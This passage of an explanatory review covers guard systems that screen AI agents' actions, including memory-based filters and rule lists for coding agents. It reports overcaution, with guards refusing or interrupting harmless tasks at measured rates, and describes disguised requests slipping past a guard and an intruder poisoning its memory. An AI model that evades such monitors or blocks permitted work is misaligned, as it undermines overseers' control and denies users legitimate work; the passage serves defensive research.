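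To measure how much learning in each part contributed, Qu and colleagues reset one part at a time to its starting version. The complete system behaved unsafely in 19.8% of ordinary test tasks. Resetting the memory raised this to 26.4%, while resetting the rules made no difference. When someone was attacking the agent, resetting the memory also reduced safety and useful work more than resetting the rules did, though the differences were only a few percentage points. The system's prompt and tool policy had also been updated through learning and may have compensated for the missing rules. Still, the result suggests that a small store of difficult cases can be worth keeping alongside a set of rules.

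### A memory that changes in use

Operators can update these systems while they are running. Choi and colleagues tested this by leaving one method of disguise out of MEMBRANE's initial learning and then letting the system learn from live requests that used it. Another language model judged whether each verdict was right. For the method that had been hardest to detect, the share of harmful AgentHarm tasks that MEMBRANE allowed fell from 74% to 35%, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5% to 17%. MEMBRANE improved overall in 11 of 12 such tests on two benchmarks, but in most of them it also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

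A memory that accepts new cells can be corrupted with false ones. When Choi and colleagues simulated an intruder writing false cells directly to the memory, the false-block rate rose from 11% to 32%. Giving unreviewed cells much less weight in retrieval brought the rate back to 11%. In these tests the false cells barely changed how many harmful requests got through, but an intruder who also knew the guard's instructions might get more through. An operator should therefore control who can add cells, just as a company controls who can edit its policy.

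### Writing the boundaries into the policy

If a policy is short enough to send with every request, an operator can put the examples directly into the rules, and the system doesn't need to retrieve anything. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) measured how much this helps. Beno's company, Agent Approve, makes a product that checks coding agents' actions against a list of rules, and the study tests that product's rules and design. Beno has published the data, rule texts and code, so others can check the results.

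Each rule pairs a type of action, such as permanently deleting data, with a decision to allow it, block it or ask the user. Most of the 24 models tested were decision models, a recent type that gives a probability for every rule in one pass and writes no text. A rule applies if its probability is at least 0.5.

Users' real actions are private, so Beno built a synthetic dataset of 2,643 tool calls in 106 groups. Each group comes from one scenario, such as cleaning up a code repository, and mixes hazardous actions with harmless ones that look similar, such as a trial run of a deletion, a move to the trash, or a note that quotes a delete command. GPT-6 wrote the calls and labeled them under 28 rules. Claude Opus 5.5 then labeled them again without seeing the first labels, and the two models agreed 99.9% of the time. The main results cover 1,108 calls that Beno set aside before testing any model,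 and the 23 rules that call for blocking an action or asking the user and can be applied without further context.

In the first condition, each rule was a one-sentence definition. In the second, each rule also had a list of examples and counterexamples. The rule on permanent deletion, for instance, covered deleting temporary files that a program could easily recreate. It excluded moving files to the trash, trial runs, and text that only mentions a delete command.

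The lists raised recall for all 23 models in this comparison, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. They also reduced needless interruptions for 22 of the models. A needless interruption occurs when a model wrongly applies at least one of the 23 rules to a harmless action, so even rare errors on each rule add up.

The table compares Jev 1.14, a strong decision model from the company TypeSafe, with Clef Flash, a weaker one from Cloudflare. Claude wrote one set of lists and GPT-6 the other. Each cell shows recall, then the share of harmless actions interrupted.

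| Rule text | Jev 1.14 | Clef Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 89.3% / 30.6% | 54.0% / 12.3% |
| With Claude's lists | 98.2% / 4.8% | 80.1% / 11.1% |
| With GPT-6's lists | 97.8% / 4.4% | 73.3% / 8.3% |
| With Claude's lists, names removed | 98.4% / 5.2% | 70.1% / 9.1% |
| New scenarios, definitions only | 84.6% / 25.0% | 50.1% / 5.0% |
| New scenarios, with Claude's lists | 95.6% / 6.7% | 69.7% / 11.7% |

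For Jev, the number of interrupted actions fell from 77 to 12 out of 252. The share of hazardous actions that it missed under every relevant rule fell from 3.1% to 1.3%. It answered in about 0.12 seconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests, so a company could afford to check every action this way.

Beno created the new scenarios after the first experiments. They come from 16 additional groups and contain 320 tool calls. Recall rose for 22 of the 23 models and interruptions fell for 21, so the benefit isn't limited to the original scenarios. But this test has only 60 harmless actions, so Clef Flash's increase in interruptions from 5.0% to 11.7% is a difference of only four actions.

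### Boundaries or strings to match?

These gains might arise because the model treats the lists as stored cases and flags any action that shares a command with an example, or because it uses the lists to learn where the rule's boundary lies. Beno expected the models to depend on the names of commands and tools, but concluded that strong models use the boundaries.

Two controls support this conclusion. In the first, Beno replaced the specific names in the lists with descriptions of what the commands do. The ten strongest models' recall changed by at most half a percentage point. Six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points, so they relied partly on the names. But even Clef Flash, which lost the most, kept 16 of the 26 points it had gained.

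In the second control, Beno rewrote the lists as paragraphs that kept the same boundaries and specific names. Three strong models, including Jev, stayed within half a point of their earlier recall and raised no more false alarms than before. Clef Flash, the only weak model in this test, lost 6.4 points.

The lists also look more like rules than stored cases. One item covers any deletion that is part of a longer series of commands, which is much more abstract than a record of one action. By Hahn and Chater's standard, it is closer to a clause of a rule than to an exemplar. The cells in MEMBRANE are similar, whereas Class-RAG and AgentAuditor store actual cases.

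The controls do not fully rule out word matching. The versions without names kept words for operations, such as "push" and "reset", which a model could match. The harmless lookalikes in the dataset also closely resemble the counterexamples in the lists, since both include trial runs, moves to the trash and quoted commands. Real traffic may contain lookalikes that the lists do not cover.

The labels are a bigger complication. They follow a detailed rulebook, and the models that wrote the lists were given that rulebook but not the test cases. A classifier with only the definitions had to guess the rulebook's conventions. For example, deleting a branch of a code repository doesn't count as permanent deletion in this dataset, because a separate rule covers it. A classifier that flags it under both rules is wrong by the rulebook's standard, even though it has recognized the danger. Part of the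 increase in recall and part of the drop in false alarms are therefore due to gaps in the definitions.

This weakens the claim that the lists make a classifier better at recognizing harm, but it fits the claim that they state boundaries. It also can't fully explain the drop in interruptions. Beno counted interruptions only for actions that none of the 23 rules covered, so confusing one rule with another couldn't have caused them.

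A more direct test would reverse a boundary. For example, an operator could edit the deletion rule so that moving files to the trash counts as deletion, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the filter starts to flag such moves. Beno doesn't report a test of this kind. Changing LPG's rules barely changed its verdicts, so high recall under one set of boundaries doesn't guarantee that a filter will follow a different set.
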